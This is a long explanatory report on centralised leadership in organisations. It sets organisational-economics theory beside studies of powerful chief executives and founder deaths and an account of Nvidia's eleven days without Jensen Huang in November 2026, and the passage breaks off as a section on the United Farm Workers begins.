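# Centralised leadership in AI companies and AI systems: direction, adaptability and brittleness

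## What centralised leadership is and what theory predicts

Centralised leadership means that one person or a small body holds most of the important decision rights in an organisation. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given question, such as how large a budget should be, whom to hire or whether to release a product. Company founders often hold many such rights, as do military commanders and the leaders of some social movements. People have long argued over the merits of centralised leadership. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991), an economist's account of how human error affects organisations, refers to Plato's ranking of political systems, which places aristocracy at the top and tyranny at the bottom even though both concentrate power.

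The argument about centralised leadership now extends to AI companies and AI systems. In an AI company, a founder or a small board may decide what to build and when to release it. In some AI systems, one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among other models and combines their results.

Supporters of centralised leadership usually point to coherence, the degree to which the parts of an organisation act on one plan. Critics point to brittleness, a tendency to work well in expected conditions but fail sharply when the centre errs, disappears or meets a new situation. Both camps claim adaptability, the ability to notice that a plan is failing and change it in time. An organisation can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. For example, a single leader can change a plan in an afternoon but may be the last to learn that it is failing.

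### Who decides, who knows and who can remove the decider

Talk of a "centralised" organisation often runs together three separate facts: who decides, who holds the information, and who can remove the decider.

*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that the information a group needs for its decisions is almost always scattered among its members. The work of turning that information into a decision can be done by one person, the whole group or any number in between. A founder who signs off on every hire has centralised the decisions, but the knowledge of which candidates are good probably still lies with the people who interviewed them.

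How easily a leader can be removed is a separate question from how much power they have. Two chief executives can have the same day-to-day powers, but the board can dismiss one, while the other controls enough votes to replace the board. An organisation chart would not show this difference. It matters only when something has gone badly wrong, when the ability to remove a leader is most important.

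Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors that the top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

Their model has a leader and a subordinate looking for a project to pursue. The leader has probability E of learning what each possible project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise that probability by putting in more time and effort. An informed leader picks the project she likes best. An uninformed leader with an informed subordinate approves whatever he proposes, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. If neither is informed, they pursue no project. So the leader has real authority over a fraction E of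 decisions and the subordinate over a fraction (1 − E)e, even though the leader holds all the formal authority.

Some invented figures illustrate the model's central trade-off, in which more control for the leader means less initiative from the subordinate. Suppose the leader has time to study 20% of proposals (E = 0.2) and the subordinate is well informed about 70%. She then decides 20% of cases, he decides 56%, and the remaining 24% lapse. Now suppose she studies 60% of proposals. The subordinate knows that she will probably overrule him, so he puts in less effort. If his effort falls in proportion to her absence, he is informed only 35% of the time. She now decides 60% of cases, he decides 14%, and 26% lapse. The leader has much more control, but the organisation acts on slightly fewer proposals than before, because his drop in effort outweighs her extra attention.

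Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority to subordinates while formal authority stays with the leader: overload, urgency, a leader's reputation for leaving small matters alone, and having several superiors who must agree before they can intervene. For example, company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it, because by then they have no time to do anything else.

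The model also predicts that a subordinate will sometimes withhold early information that would make the leader's own investigation easier. If she can overrule him, he gains by sharing it only if, on average, her informed choice serves him better than the chance to get his own way. He therefore stays silent when he is well informed and their interests diverge. A subordinate with the final say has no such reason to withhold information, because nobody can use it against him. The model implies that a leader who keeps the final say on every decision may hear less from her staff, and will hear least on the questions where they disagree with her.

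The same paper models removal as contingent delegation, in which somebody hands over authority but can take it back with some difficulty. Examples include the impeachment of a president, a takeover, and a proxy fight, in which dissident shareholders try to vote out a company's directors. The people entitled to remove a leader do so only when they find that the loss from the leader's errors outweighs the burden of removal. Some errors are therefore too small to justify removing any leader. The harder removal is, the larger these tolerated errors can be, with no upper limit if nobody can remove the leader.

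Three questions apply to every case in the following sections: what the centre made possible, how people caught or missed its errors, and what happened when the centre changed or somebody removed it. To credit the centre with a success, one needs some reason to think that a less centralised group would have failed at the same thing. For errors, the most useful evidence is usually how long the organisation took to change its plan after the first internal warning. The loss of a leader reveals little if the leader had already handed most of the real authority to others.

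### Local knowledge against coordination

The best-known argument against central direction comes from Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He was arguing against the planning of whole economies, when economists were disputing whether a planner could allocate resources rationally without market prices. His argument concerns knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, as distinct from scientific knowledge. Almost everyone has some of this knowledge, but others benefit from it only if the person who has it makes the decision or helps to make it. A central authority has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter for a particular decision.

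*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), in its reconstruction of the argument, gives two reasons why better reporting would not fully solve a centre's problem with local knowledge. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so the people who hold it cannot write it down as general rules. The environment also keeps changing, so a centre with perfect reports may still react too late. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) treats this second difficulty as a trade-off. A wider and better synchronised picture helps the parts of a network coordinate, but it takes longer to assemble and is therefore more out of date.

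Hayek also argues, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that the "man on the spot" cannot decide solely on the basis of what he knows about his own surroundings. He needs to know how his choices fit with everyone else's. Hayek's answer was the price system, which compresses information about scarcity and demand into one number that people can act on without knowing its causes. People who cite the essay sometimes leave out this need for coordination, which makes it sound like a case for leaving everyone alone.

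This limits how far the argument applies within a company. Knowledge is scattered inside an organisation too, but prices mostly don't coordinate the people who hold it. Two research teams can't use market prices to find out whether they are building incompatible parts of the same system, nor can a safety team use them to decide whether a product should wait. Companies need another way to coordinate this work, and usually a boss does it.

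The business historian Alfred Chandler thought coordination had to be centralised, because without a managerial hierarchy a large enterprise is little more than a federation of autonomous offices. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, instead gave his division managers vast authority and set up committees where they could exchange ideas. One of these, the General Technical Committee of 1923, could make recommendations but did not give orders. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) examines when each approach works better.

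Their organisation has two divisions. Each must make a decision d that suits its own local conditions θ while also staying close to the decision of the other. The profit of the first division is

π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where K₁ is the most it could earn. The first squared term is the loss from adapting badly to local conditions and the second is the loss from failing to match the other division. The number δ measures how much matching matters. Only the manager of a division sees its local conditions, and each manager gives a weight λ to his own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = ½ he is impartial and at λ = 1 he cares only about his own patch. Either the managers talk to each other and then decide separately, or both report to a headquarters that makes both decisions.

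Headquarters always coordinates decisions better than division managers do and adapts them less well to local conditions. Managers exaggerate in what they report because each wants the other division's decision to suit his own division. They exaggerate less to headquarters than to each other, since its aims are closer to theirs than a rival division's are. But as coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local detail, and managers respond by exaggerating more to it. They exaggerate less to each other, because each becomes keener to avoid a clash and so listens better.

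According to the paper's formulae, headquarters loses nearly all of its advantage in learning about local conditions as coordination becomes more important (as δ rises). If managers weigh their own division three times as heavily as the other (λ = 0.75) and δ = 1, about 7% of the uncertainty remains after they report to headquarters, against 12% when they talk to each other. When δ = 10, the figures are 9.6% and 10.3%.

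Centralising therefore gives better results overall only if the need for coordination is large and managers also strongly favour their own divisions. If managers weight their own division against the other by less than 17 to 11, leaving decisions with the divisions is better at any finite δ. The difference can also be small: with δ = 1 and λ = 0.75, the expected loss is 0.441 under headquarters and 0.448 under the divisions, in units of the total uncertainty about local conditions. With λ = 0.6, the divisions do slightly better, at 0.420 against 0.421.

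Alonso and colleagues' conclusions depend heavily on their assumption that the manager at headquarters is benevolent and wants the highest profit for the whole organisation. Their model gives no reason to trust a founder with a private cause to coordinate the organisation. It does suggest a less drastic remedy to try before centralising, which is to make managers care more about each other's results.

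*Too Big to Monitor?* (2025) cites work from 2007 showing that firms are more likely to decentralise if they are closer to the technological frontier or operate in more varied environments. Firms choose their own structure, so this pattern cannot prove that decentralising helped them. Still, it suggests that leading AI companies, which work about as close to the frontier as a company can, would spread decision rights widely, so cases where a founder keeps those rights need explaining.

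### One reviewer or two

Knowledge and coordination are about making a good plan. A separate body of theory assumes bad judgement and describes how its effects depend on the decision-making structure. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two such structures in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one reviewer and then a second approve it. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can launch it alone.

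Suppose two reviewers err independently, and each approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If both must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reviewers reject it, so a good project passes with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Requiring both approvals therefore stops more bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

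In this model, a leader who can approve a project over anyone's objection, and reject it over anyone's support, is the single reviewer, with pass rates of 0.8 and 0.3. Most people would call a company under such a leader a hierarchy, but the model uses that word for a structure in which two people each have a veto.

The table applies this to 100 projects, half of them good. It shows the net result if a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, and if it gains three times as much.

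| Arrangement | Good projects passed (of 50) | Bad projects passed (of 50) | Net result, gain 1 and loss 1 | Net result, gain 3 and loss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 15 | 25 | 105 |
| Both must approve | 32 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 91.5 |
| Either may approve | 48 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 118.5 |

The single reviewer comes in the middle both times, and would do so with other numbers too. If p is the chance that one reviewer passes a project, requiring both to approve lowers it by p(1 − p), and letting either approve raises it by the same amount. The single reviewer's chance of passing a project is therefore always the average of the other two, so one of the two-person arrangements does at least as well whatever the stakes. Requiring both approvals is better where a mistaken approval would do great harm, as with the release of a dangerous product, while letting either person approve is better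 where a missed opportunity is the greater worry, as in early research.

A lone reviewer is cheaper and faster than a committee, because only one person has to be paid and read the file, and nobody waits for a colleague. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, grant that committees take up working hours, and attribute their popularity to a reluctance to leave important questions to one person. The extra hours matter more when conditions change quickly, because a slightly better decision that comes a month late may be worse than a prompt one.

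The pass rates are averages over many projects, but an organisation goes through only one sequence of projects, so the spread matters too. Sah compares a society to a fortune divided equally among investment managers who act independently and differ in skill. Good and bad managers offset each other when there are many, whereas with a single manager the whole fortune depends on that person's ability. If the managers are drawn at random from the same pool and there are no economies of scale, the expected result is the same and only the volatility differs. *Fallible Executives, Centralization of Decision-Making and Corporate Performance* applies the hypothesis to firms, whose record the next section covers.

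Volatility can do harm even when the average is unchanged if there is a level from which recovery is very hard, such as the collapse of a country's credit rating. Suppose each decider has a one-in-five chance of losing everything they control, and an organisation cannot recover from losing more than half of what it has. With one decider, the chance of ruin is 20%. With four independent deciders who control a quarter each, at least three must fail to cause ruin, so the chance is below 3%. One bad ruler can do damage that outlasts him by many years, and Sah argues that this can outweigh real economies of scale in decision making.

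When so much depends on one leader, people will try hard to choose a good one. The Chinese imperial examinations and Britain's colonial civil services were based on this idea. Sah accepts that selection by merit is better than bribery and nepotism but doubts that it closes the gap. One problem is that candidates learn to pass the test. A more serious one is that the test changes more slowly than the job, and nobody can fully foresee which qualities the job will need next. A larger group of decision-makers is more likely to include someone who has those qualities.

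He also warns against judging centralised systems only by their successes, because their performance varies so widely that some will always succeed spectacularly. Observers used to cite South Korea and Singapore as proof that concentrated political authority brings rapid growth, even though most developing countries of the period had concentrated authority and most of them performed poorly. The same caution applies to citing famous founders as evidence for centralised leadership in companies.

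### Why seven advisers can be worth little more than one

The results so far assume that people err independently. If two reviewers always make the same mistakes, both approve or neither does, and the pass rates return to 0.8 and 0.3 whatever the approval rule. Most real groups fall somewhere between independent and identical errors, and a short calculation shows where.

Let n people each estimate the same quantity, and let s be the typical size of each one's error (strictly, its standard deviation). Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them: 0 if they err independently, 1 if they err identically. To find the variance of their average, add up the variances and covariances of all the members and divide by n². There are n variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². So

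variance of the average = (1/n²)[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates among language models, follows the same steps and notes that when the correlation differs between pairs, r can stand for the average. Adding members shrinks the second term in the bracket but doesn't change the first.

If the errors of a seven-member board are uncorrelated (r = 0), its average judgement has a typical error of s√(1/7), or 0.38s, which is much lower than any one member's typical error of s. If r = 0.8, the board's typical error is 0.91s, so the six additional people reduce the error by 9%. Even an infinitely large board with the same correlation would have a typical error of 0.89s.

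The group is worth n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent judges, which comes to 1.2 for seven people at r = 0.8 and can never exceed 1/r, or 1.25 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper bounds in their more general model "remarkably low". *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the 1/r ceiling for panels of language models acting as judges, which is relevant to the later discussion of groups of agents built from copies of one model.

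The formula covers only errors that scatter around the truth, which favours groups in one respect. If every member starts with the same bias, averaging does not reduce it.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) traced the correlation between judges, r, to five factors, including the number of cues they consult and how reliably they use them. The correlation among the cues themselves was central. Judges who work from overlapping evidence will agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A dominant leader can easily produce such agreement unintentionally by hiring like-minded people, who then read the same briefing and learn which objections annoy the leader. Even with an impressive board, such an organisation may catch errors only about as well as one and a quarter independent people would.

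Adding members can still help, and the same two authors found that an additional judge typically helps more than an additional cue. But once r is high, lowering it reduces error far more than enlarging the group does. Cutting r from 0.8 to 0.4 in the board of seven lowers the typical error to 0.70s, which no number of additional like-minded members could achieve.

### Four predictions

The first prediction is that centralised organisations will have more extreme results. It concerns how much outcomes vary, not whether they are better or worse on average, so neither a brilliant success nor a disaster under one leader would refute it. It would be false if organisations with one dominant decision-maker performed about as uniformly as the rest.

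They should also change course faster once the leader has decided, because she does not have to wait for anyone's agreement. Sah observes that coordination among many deciders almost always brings delay, and that the delay probably does more harm when conditions change quickly. This is the least secure of the predictions, because local knowledge reaches the centre late and a leader in a hurry has no time to investigate, so she may just approve what her subordinates had already chosen. In the cases, we need to separate the time it took to notice a problem from the time it took to act on it.

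Centralised organisations should be worse at correcting errors. The lone reviewer passes more than three times as many bad projects as a pair who must both agree. Subordinates have reasons to keep awkward information from a leader who can overrule them, and advisers who depend on one person tend to share that person's mistakes. If this is right, records of failed decisions should often contain an early warning that had no effect. Outsiders who can remove the leader should help correct errors, provided they know enough to use that power and can use it without ruinous consequences.

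Finally, a centralised organisation should depend heavily on succession, the passing of a leader's powers, knowledge and standing to someone else. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people appoint them. For example, suppose an organisation has two posts, and a good manager chooses a good successor 80% of the time and a bad manager 40% of the time. In the long run, two-thirds of managers are good, whoever does the choosing. If each manager picks their own successor, both managers are bad 11% of the time and both are good 44% of the time. If one manager picks for both posts, those figures rise to 15% and 48%.

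Handing over to the chosen successor is a further difficulty. A signature can transfer formal authority, but real authority depends on knowing what is going on, and a new leader starts out knowing less than the old one did. For a while she will approve many things she does not understand. Whether the organisation gets through that period depends on how much the people below her know and how used they are to making decisions.

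## Firms with powerful chief executives, and Nvidia after its founder left

Companies publish comparable figures every year, so they are useful for testing whether centralised organisations have more extreme results. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested this on 336 firms from the 1998 Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies. They excluded financial firms and utilities, and followed the remaining firms from 1992 to 1999.

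Outsiders can't observe how much a chief executive decides, so Adams and colleagues used three stand-ins for power. The first is whether the chief executive founded the firm. The second is whether the chief executive is the only company executive on the board, since executives with board seats tend to have more say in big decisions. The third is whether the chief executive holds all the top titles, either as both chair and president or as chair of a firm with no president or chief operating officer. A separate president is often the heir apparent, who learns the job by sharing it.

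Founders were in charge in 9% of the firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year). The chief executive was the only insider on the board in 29% and held concentrated titles in 41%. The three measures are only weakly correlated, with a highest correlation of 0.19 between any two.

### Wider swings in both directions

The main test has two steps. The first removes the part of each firm's monthly share return that follows the stock market:

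R = βM + u

Here R is the firm's return, M is the market's return, β is the firm's usual sensitivity to the market, and u is what remains. A firm with both very good and very bad months has large positive and large negative values of u. The second step is therefore to test whether the absolute value of u is larger under powerful chief executives. The test controls for the firm's industry, size, age, debt and number of business lines, and for the chief executive's shareholding and years in the job.

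On average, u was 6.5 percentage points a month. It was 18.5% larger when a founder was in charge and about 4.6% larger when the chief executive was the only insider on the board. Concentrated titles made no detectable difference.

A wide spread across firms does not by itself show that power has an effect, because the people who become powerful may be either consistently excellent or consistently poor. Adams and colleagues therefore also measured how much each firm's results varied over time. Monthly returns were about 22% more volatile under founders. Return on assets, which is profit as a share of what the firm owns, was roughly 26% to 40% more variable, depending on which of the three measures of power was used.

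They also added the three measures together into one index and compared the 69 firms whose chief executives were most powerful with the 69 whose chief executives were least powerful. Average returns over the eight years varied almost twice as much in the first group, which contained both the best and the worst performers.

Chief executives' power had virtually no effect on variability in industries that give them little room for choice, such as oil refining. In industries that give them a lot, such as industrial machinery, more power by any of the three measures increased variability. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the leader's decisions cause the swings, because a powerful leader with little to decide should make no difference.

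However, a chief executive's involvement in choosing directors was unrelated to variability. Adams and colleagues suggest that power over fellow executives may matter more for variability than power over the board. That would fit the distinction between how much a chief executive decides and whether they can be removed, since most boards take little part in daily decisions.

### Averages, reverse causation and luck

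Firms with powerful chief executives did not perform worse on average. Founder-led firms had a return on assets about 1.7 percentage points higher than otherwise similar firms, and investors valued them more highly relative to their book value. When the chief executive was the only insider on the board, return on assets was about 1.2 points lower, but market valuation was higher. Giving one person several top titles had no visible effect on either measure.

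The comparison of averages needs more caution than the comparison of spreads. Every firm in the sample was on the 1998 list, so founders who had ruined their companies by then are missing. Adams and colleagues point out that leaving out these failures should reduce the measured variability under powerful leaders, which makes their main result harder to find. But it also raises the founders' average, because founders who still run one of the country's largest companies have already been unusually successful.

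Extreme results could also lead to concentrated power. A chief executive with a run of spectacular results might use them to gain power, and a firm in trouble might hand power to one person so that it can act quickly. Adams and colleagues therefore checked which came first. Returns in the top or bottom 15% became more likely after a chief executive became the only insider on the board. Such returns did not make a chief executive more likely to become the only insider and, if anything, made it less likely.

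This check provides little evidence about founders, who show the largest effect, because founder status changed in only 1% of firm-years. For founders, the paper instead uses whether the founder had died before the period began and how many founders there had been. Both influence whether a founder is in charge but should not otherwise affect volatility in the 1990s. Using only the differences in leadership that these two facts predict, the estimated effect of a founder on the standard deviation of monthly returns rises from 0.021 to 0.089.

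Adams and colleagues take this as a sign that reverse causation had been hiding part of the effect. But the average standard deviation in the sample is 0.094, so the larger estimate implies that a founder nearly doubles a firm's volatility, which is hard to believe. Firms whose founders have died probably differ from the others in ways that a simple control for age does not capture.

It is also unclear whether founder-led firms have more variable results because founders hold more power or because they are more inclined to take risks. The findings for sole insiders help a little, since these executives need not be founders, but the effect is much smaller. The safest conclusion is that concentrated power goes with more extreme results, though nobody has established how much more extreme.

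Bris and Zargari object more broadly that much of the measured "CEO effect" may be chance. Suppose a firm's yearly profits over 20 years are pure luck, and four chief executives run it for five years each. Their average profits will still differ, because five years are too few for good and bad luck to cancel out. Who was in charge will therefore appear to explain (4 − 1)/(20 − 1), or about 16%, of the variation in profits on average.

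This objection is a serious problem for ranking individual leaders. It weakens the finding about variability less, because luck should spread the results of weak chief executives as widely as those of powerful ones. It also strengthens Sah's warning against judging centralised systems only by their successes.

### Two findings about hard times

A leader who decides alone should have an advantage when events move quickly. In *Powerful CEOs in uncertain times*, Zheng (2022) looked for this advantage among 2,732 listed American firms between 1999 and 2020. Zheng measured power mainly by whether the chief executive also chairs the board, and measured uncertainty in each industry by share price volatility and the fraction of firms that leave the stock exchange each year.

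Boards became less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives as uncertainty rose. This might only show that such people are hard to remove when replacing them is risky, but Zheng reasons that their firms should then do worse in uncertain times and their pay should rise. Instead, sales growth and market valuation were about the same as at other firms, return on assets was higher, and the gap in pay did not widen.

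The stock market crash at the start of the Covid pandemic was a clearer test, because boards had no time to change leaders. Between 20 February and 20 March 2020, firms with powerful chief executives had returns 2.8% higher than other firms. There was no such difference in the same weeks of 2019.

Zheng offers two explanations. A chief executive who chairs the board does not have to wait for its approval, and he has less reason to withhold information from it. The second explanation matches Aghion and Tirole's prediction about withheld information, if the chief executive is treated as the subordinate and the board as the boss.

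The evidence for both explanations is indirect. Dismissals fell only at firms whose earnings were hard for outside analysts to forecast and, in a separate comparison, only at firms whose directors sat on many other boards. Neither comparison includes direct evidence that anyone shared information or decided faster. A month of share prices also cannot show that powerful leaders made better decisions in the crash, because few of those decisions could have produced results by then and the prices mostly reflect what investors expected.

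In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom, Lucking and colleagues (2021) seem to have found the opposite. They used surveys of manufacturing plants in ten countries, together with official American data, to measure how much plant managers could decide about matters such as hiring, investment or new products without asking headquarters. In the industries that the 2008 financial crisis hit hardest, firms that had given plant managers more power beforehand did better than centralised ones. Their explanation, which is close to Hayek's, is that local information becomes more valuable when conditions are turbulent.

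Zheng measures the chief executive's power relative to the board, while Aghion and colleagues measure headquarters' power relative to the plants. A chief executive can chair her own board and still let her plant managers make their own decisions, in which case both findings predict that her firm will do well in a crisis.

The shocks differed as well. In the first weeks of the pandemic, only a company's leaders could make the urgent decisions, such as whether to raise cash or cancel a dividend. In a long recession, a firm also has to find out which products and customers it can keep, and plant managers know more about that. The study of plants is therefore the better guide to the trade-off between central direction and local knowledge, while Zheng's study bears on whether the few people at the top should share power among themselves.

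### More summits and more deaths

Share prices may not be a good measure of how well a group performs, and mountaineering has clearer outcomes. Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams*, studied 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values had more climbers reach the summit, but also had more die on the way.

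Both differences appeared only in group expeditions. If climbers from hierarchical countries were simply stronger or more reckless, the differences should also have appeared among solo climbers. In a separate experiment, expert climbers from 27 countries expected a hierarchical team to coordinate better, but expected its members to share less information and feel less safe speaking up. A climber who notices the weather turning may say nothing if the leader has already decided to go on.

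The pattern is similar to the one in the company data, but this measure of centralised leadership is less direct because it describes the values of the climbers' home countries, not who gave the orders on the mountain. Both the extra summits and the extra deaths could also come from some teams pressing on for longer. But a leader's authority may be what keeps a team going, so centralised leadership could still be part of the explanation.

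### When a founder dies

None of this shows how much an organisation depends on its leader. Ordinary departures are a poor guide because boards often dismiss chief executives when a firm is already in trouble. Deaths in office are more informative because their timing usually has little to do with the state of the business.

*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2013) examined more than 500 deaths of entrepreneurs in Norway. Sales at their firms fell by roughly 60% on average and employment by roughly 17%, and the damage lasted for years. Most of these firms were young and small, so the founder may well have been both the best salesman and the person who knew how the product worked. A large company has more people who can take over each of these jobs.

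The evidence on established companies is mixed. Graham and colleagues (2020), cited by Zheng, found that share prices reacted more favourably when a powerful chief executive died suddenly than when a less powerful one did. Bennedsen and colleagues (2020) found that profits suffered when a long-serving chief executive went into hospital, but the illness of a recently appointed one had no significant effect.

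These two results are compatible. Losing a long-serving leader for a few weeks can hurt a company because so much knowledge and so many decisions rest with her. Investors may still welcome her permanent departure if they think the board should have replaced her years ago and could not. The share price reflects both effects, so it is an unreliable measure of how well the company can run without her.

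### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, was recently without its founder, Jensen Huang, for eleven days. He had run the company for 33 years. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, he steered its chip plans, customer deals and relations with Washington. Observer reported that he had described a flat structure with about 60 direct reports.

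With 60 direct reports and few layers of management, the chief executive hears news quickly and can step in anywhere. But even if he did nothing else in a 50-hour week, he would have only 50 minutes for each person. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader this overloaded leaves much of the real authority to the people below. Nvidia could therefore have been one of the most centralised large companies in the world, or one in which 60 executives mostly ran their own departments.

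The usual measures of power also give conflicting results for him. He counts as powerful because he co-founded the company. But the measure based on titles would have put him among the less powerful, since he was president and chief executive but not chair, a post Nvidia did not have until he left.

Huang's resignation, announced on 12 November 2026, followed revelations about his private life that raised fears of foreign espionage. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 14% early that day but closed 4.3% down. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and kept her old job. She had acted as a check on Huang's deals, so she was now responsible for both proposing large deals and reviewing them.

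Nvidia had no named successor. Two days after the resignation, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026) reported that the directors were still choosing a recruitment firm and had not formally engaged any candidates. Failing to name a successor was a serious omission for a company worth trillions of dollars, and the board could have corrected it at any time.

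On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.84 billion, more than double that of a year earlier and above the $109.28 billion analysts had expected, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Down 7.8%*. Kress called it "business as usual" and raised the forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, according to Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO, what lies ahead*. The quarter had ended before Huang left, so its revenue reflects Nvidia's performance under him. The forecast is management's opinion, and management had good reason to sound calm.

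Harvey Jones, the new chair, told investors the same day that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. He repeated this at a staff meeting on 18 November and said that Nvidia would not find a "Jensen clone", according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Rises 1.8%*. Kress told the same meeting that the annual pay review would move from March to December. Sostav's *Временный глава Nvidia пообещала сотрудникам повышение зарплат*, a Russian report on the meeting, adds that a senior employee had reportedly warned the board that Nvidia could lose key specialists.

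Five days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, which NVIDIA announced on 23 November. The directors were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior government officials, were confident that he posed no national security risk. According to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO after 11 days. What changed?*, employees, investors, business partners and customers had been pressing for his return. President Trump said he had persuaded the board himself.

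### How much of the fall was about Huang?

Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% on the day Jensen Huang returned, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's market value. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) treats that sum as the market's valuation of Huang, but the share prices before and after make this hard to accept.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Situation |
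|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $239.24 | Record close, with Huang in charge |
| 12 November | $148.80 | Low point early on the day he resigned |
| 19 November | $145.98 | Close, with Kress in charge and his return ruled out |
| 20 November | $125.53 | Close, after a report of an accounting investigation |
| 23 November | $165.05 | Close, after the board reinstated him |
| 4 December | $138.81 | Latest price, with Huang in charge |

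On 20 November, the worst day of Huang's absence, Nvidia's shares fell a little over 14% to $148.80, which means they stood at about $173 the evening before. By that evening they had already lost more than a quarter of their value since 6 October, although some of that loss may reflect the first reports about Huang, which came out a few days before he resigned. finanzen.at's *Nvidia Stock Plunge Wipes Out Nearly $500 Billion in One Day* (2026) connects the 14% drop with a different trigger, a Reuters report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting.

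Technology shares in general were falling too. A chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) shows that Nvidia lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 11.6%. MarketBeat puts Nvidia's beta at 2.32, which means that its shares usually move by 2.32% when the market moves by 1%. As a rough estimate, the market's fall would therefore account for a fall of about 27% in Nvidia's shares, leaving about 20 percentage points for everything specific to the company, including Huang's exit, the investigations, and its decision to stop selling one of its chips in China.

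On 19 November Nvidia's shares fell by 3.3%, slightly less than the 4.7% that the same formula predicts from the S&P 500's 2.02% fall that day, although finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 19* (2026) attributed the drop in Nvidia's shares to worries about leadership and AI spending.

The same correction reduces the trillion-dollar gain to about $600 billion. The S&P 500 was up by nearly 5% at noon on the day Huang returned, so Nvidia's shares would normally have risen by roughly 12%, about 20 points less than they did. This crude estimate is probably too low, because Nvidia is large enough to move the whole index.

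Nvidia's share price fell 4.3% when Huang left and rose 31% when he came back. If these changes measured his value to the company, they should have been similar in size, so neither figure is reliable on its own. Investors may have foreseen part of the loss, or guessed that he would return. His return also brought news unrelated to his management ability, above all that the government did not regard him as a security risk.

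The gain did not last either. On 4 December the shares fell 7.8% to $138.81, below their price on 19 November, when the board was still refusing to take Huang back. MarketBeat points to Huang's Senate testimony, in which he acknowledged that systems with Nvidia chips were probably being smuggled into China, and to a report of disappointing revenue at OpenAI. Investors were clearly afraid of losing Huang, but they had other fears too.

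### What the board could and could not do

Huang does not have the voting control that protects some other founders, so the directors had the formal authority to replace him. They accepted his resignation, appointed a chair and hired independent lawyers to investigate, but reinstated him before the investigation finished. Jeremy Roberts of the advisory firm Infotech, quoted by Hong, concluded that even independent boards can't rein in founders.

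That may be right, but the directors may instead have learned something from the government that removed their main concern, in which case changing course within days showed adaptability. Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is correct. One market strategist told Reuters that it will be impossible to know how far the administration and the shareholders intervened.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the episode showed how disruptive removing Huang could be. Directors who consider replacing him in future will remember the collapse in the share price, the unhappy staff and the calls from Washington, even if his absence caused only part of these problems, and they will probably tolerate larger errors from him than before.

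Some checks on him did become stronger. Jones stays on as chair, and a new committee of independent directors will oversee national security and export controls. NVIDIA is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee. That could help bad news reach the board without going through the chief executive.

The eleven days were too short to show whether Nvidia can design and sell chips as well without Huang. If it can't, senior engineers would leave, new products would be delayed or customers would be lost, but most of this would take months or years to show. The two available opinions of Kress's leadership cover the same short period, in which no one could have planned a chip. Daniel Newman, who runs a technology research firm, said of Kress that "she just wasn't him" and thought she would have needed a stronger team around her on technology and products. A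 former employee thought she had handled the transition with skill.

Huang's return ended the experiment of running NVIDIA without him and removed the pressure to find a successor. The measures NVIDIA announced with his reinstatement cover compliance and national security, but none provides for the next time he leaves.

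## Two movements built around a founder: the United Farm Workers and General Semantics

Eleven days is too short to show what an organisation loses with its leader, but social movements can leave decades of evidence. Cesar Chavez led the United Farm Workers (UFW), a union of Californian farm labourers, from 1962 until he died in 1993. Under him, the union beat much richer rivals and then lost most of its members. Because the leader stayed the same, the case best shows what can happen when the structure around him changes. General Semantics, a programme for teaching people to reason better, lost its founder in 1950 and slowly declined.

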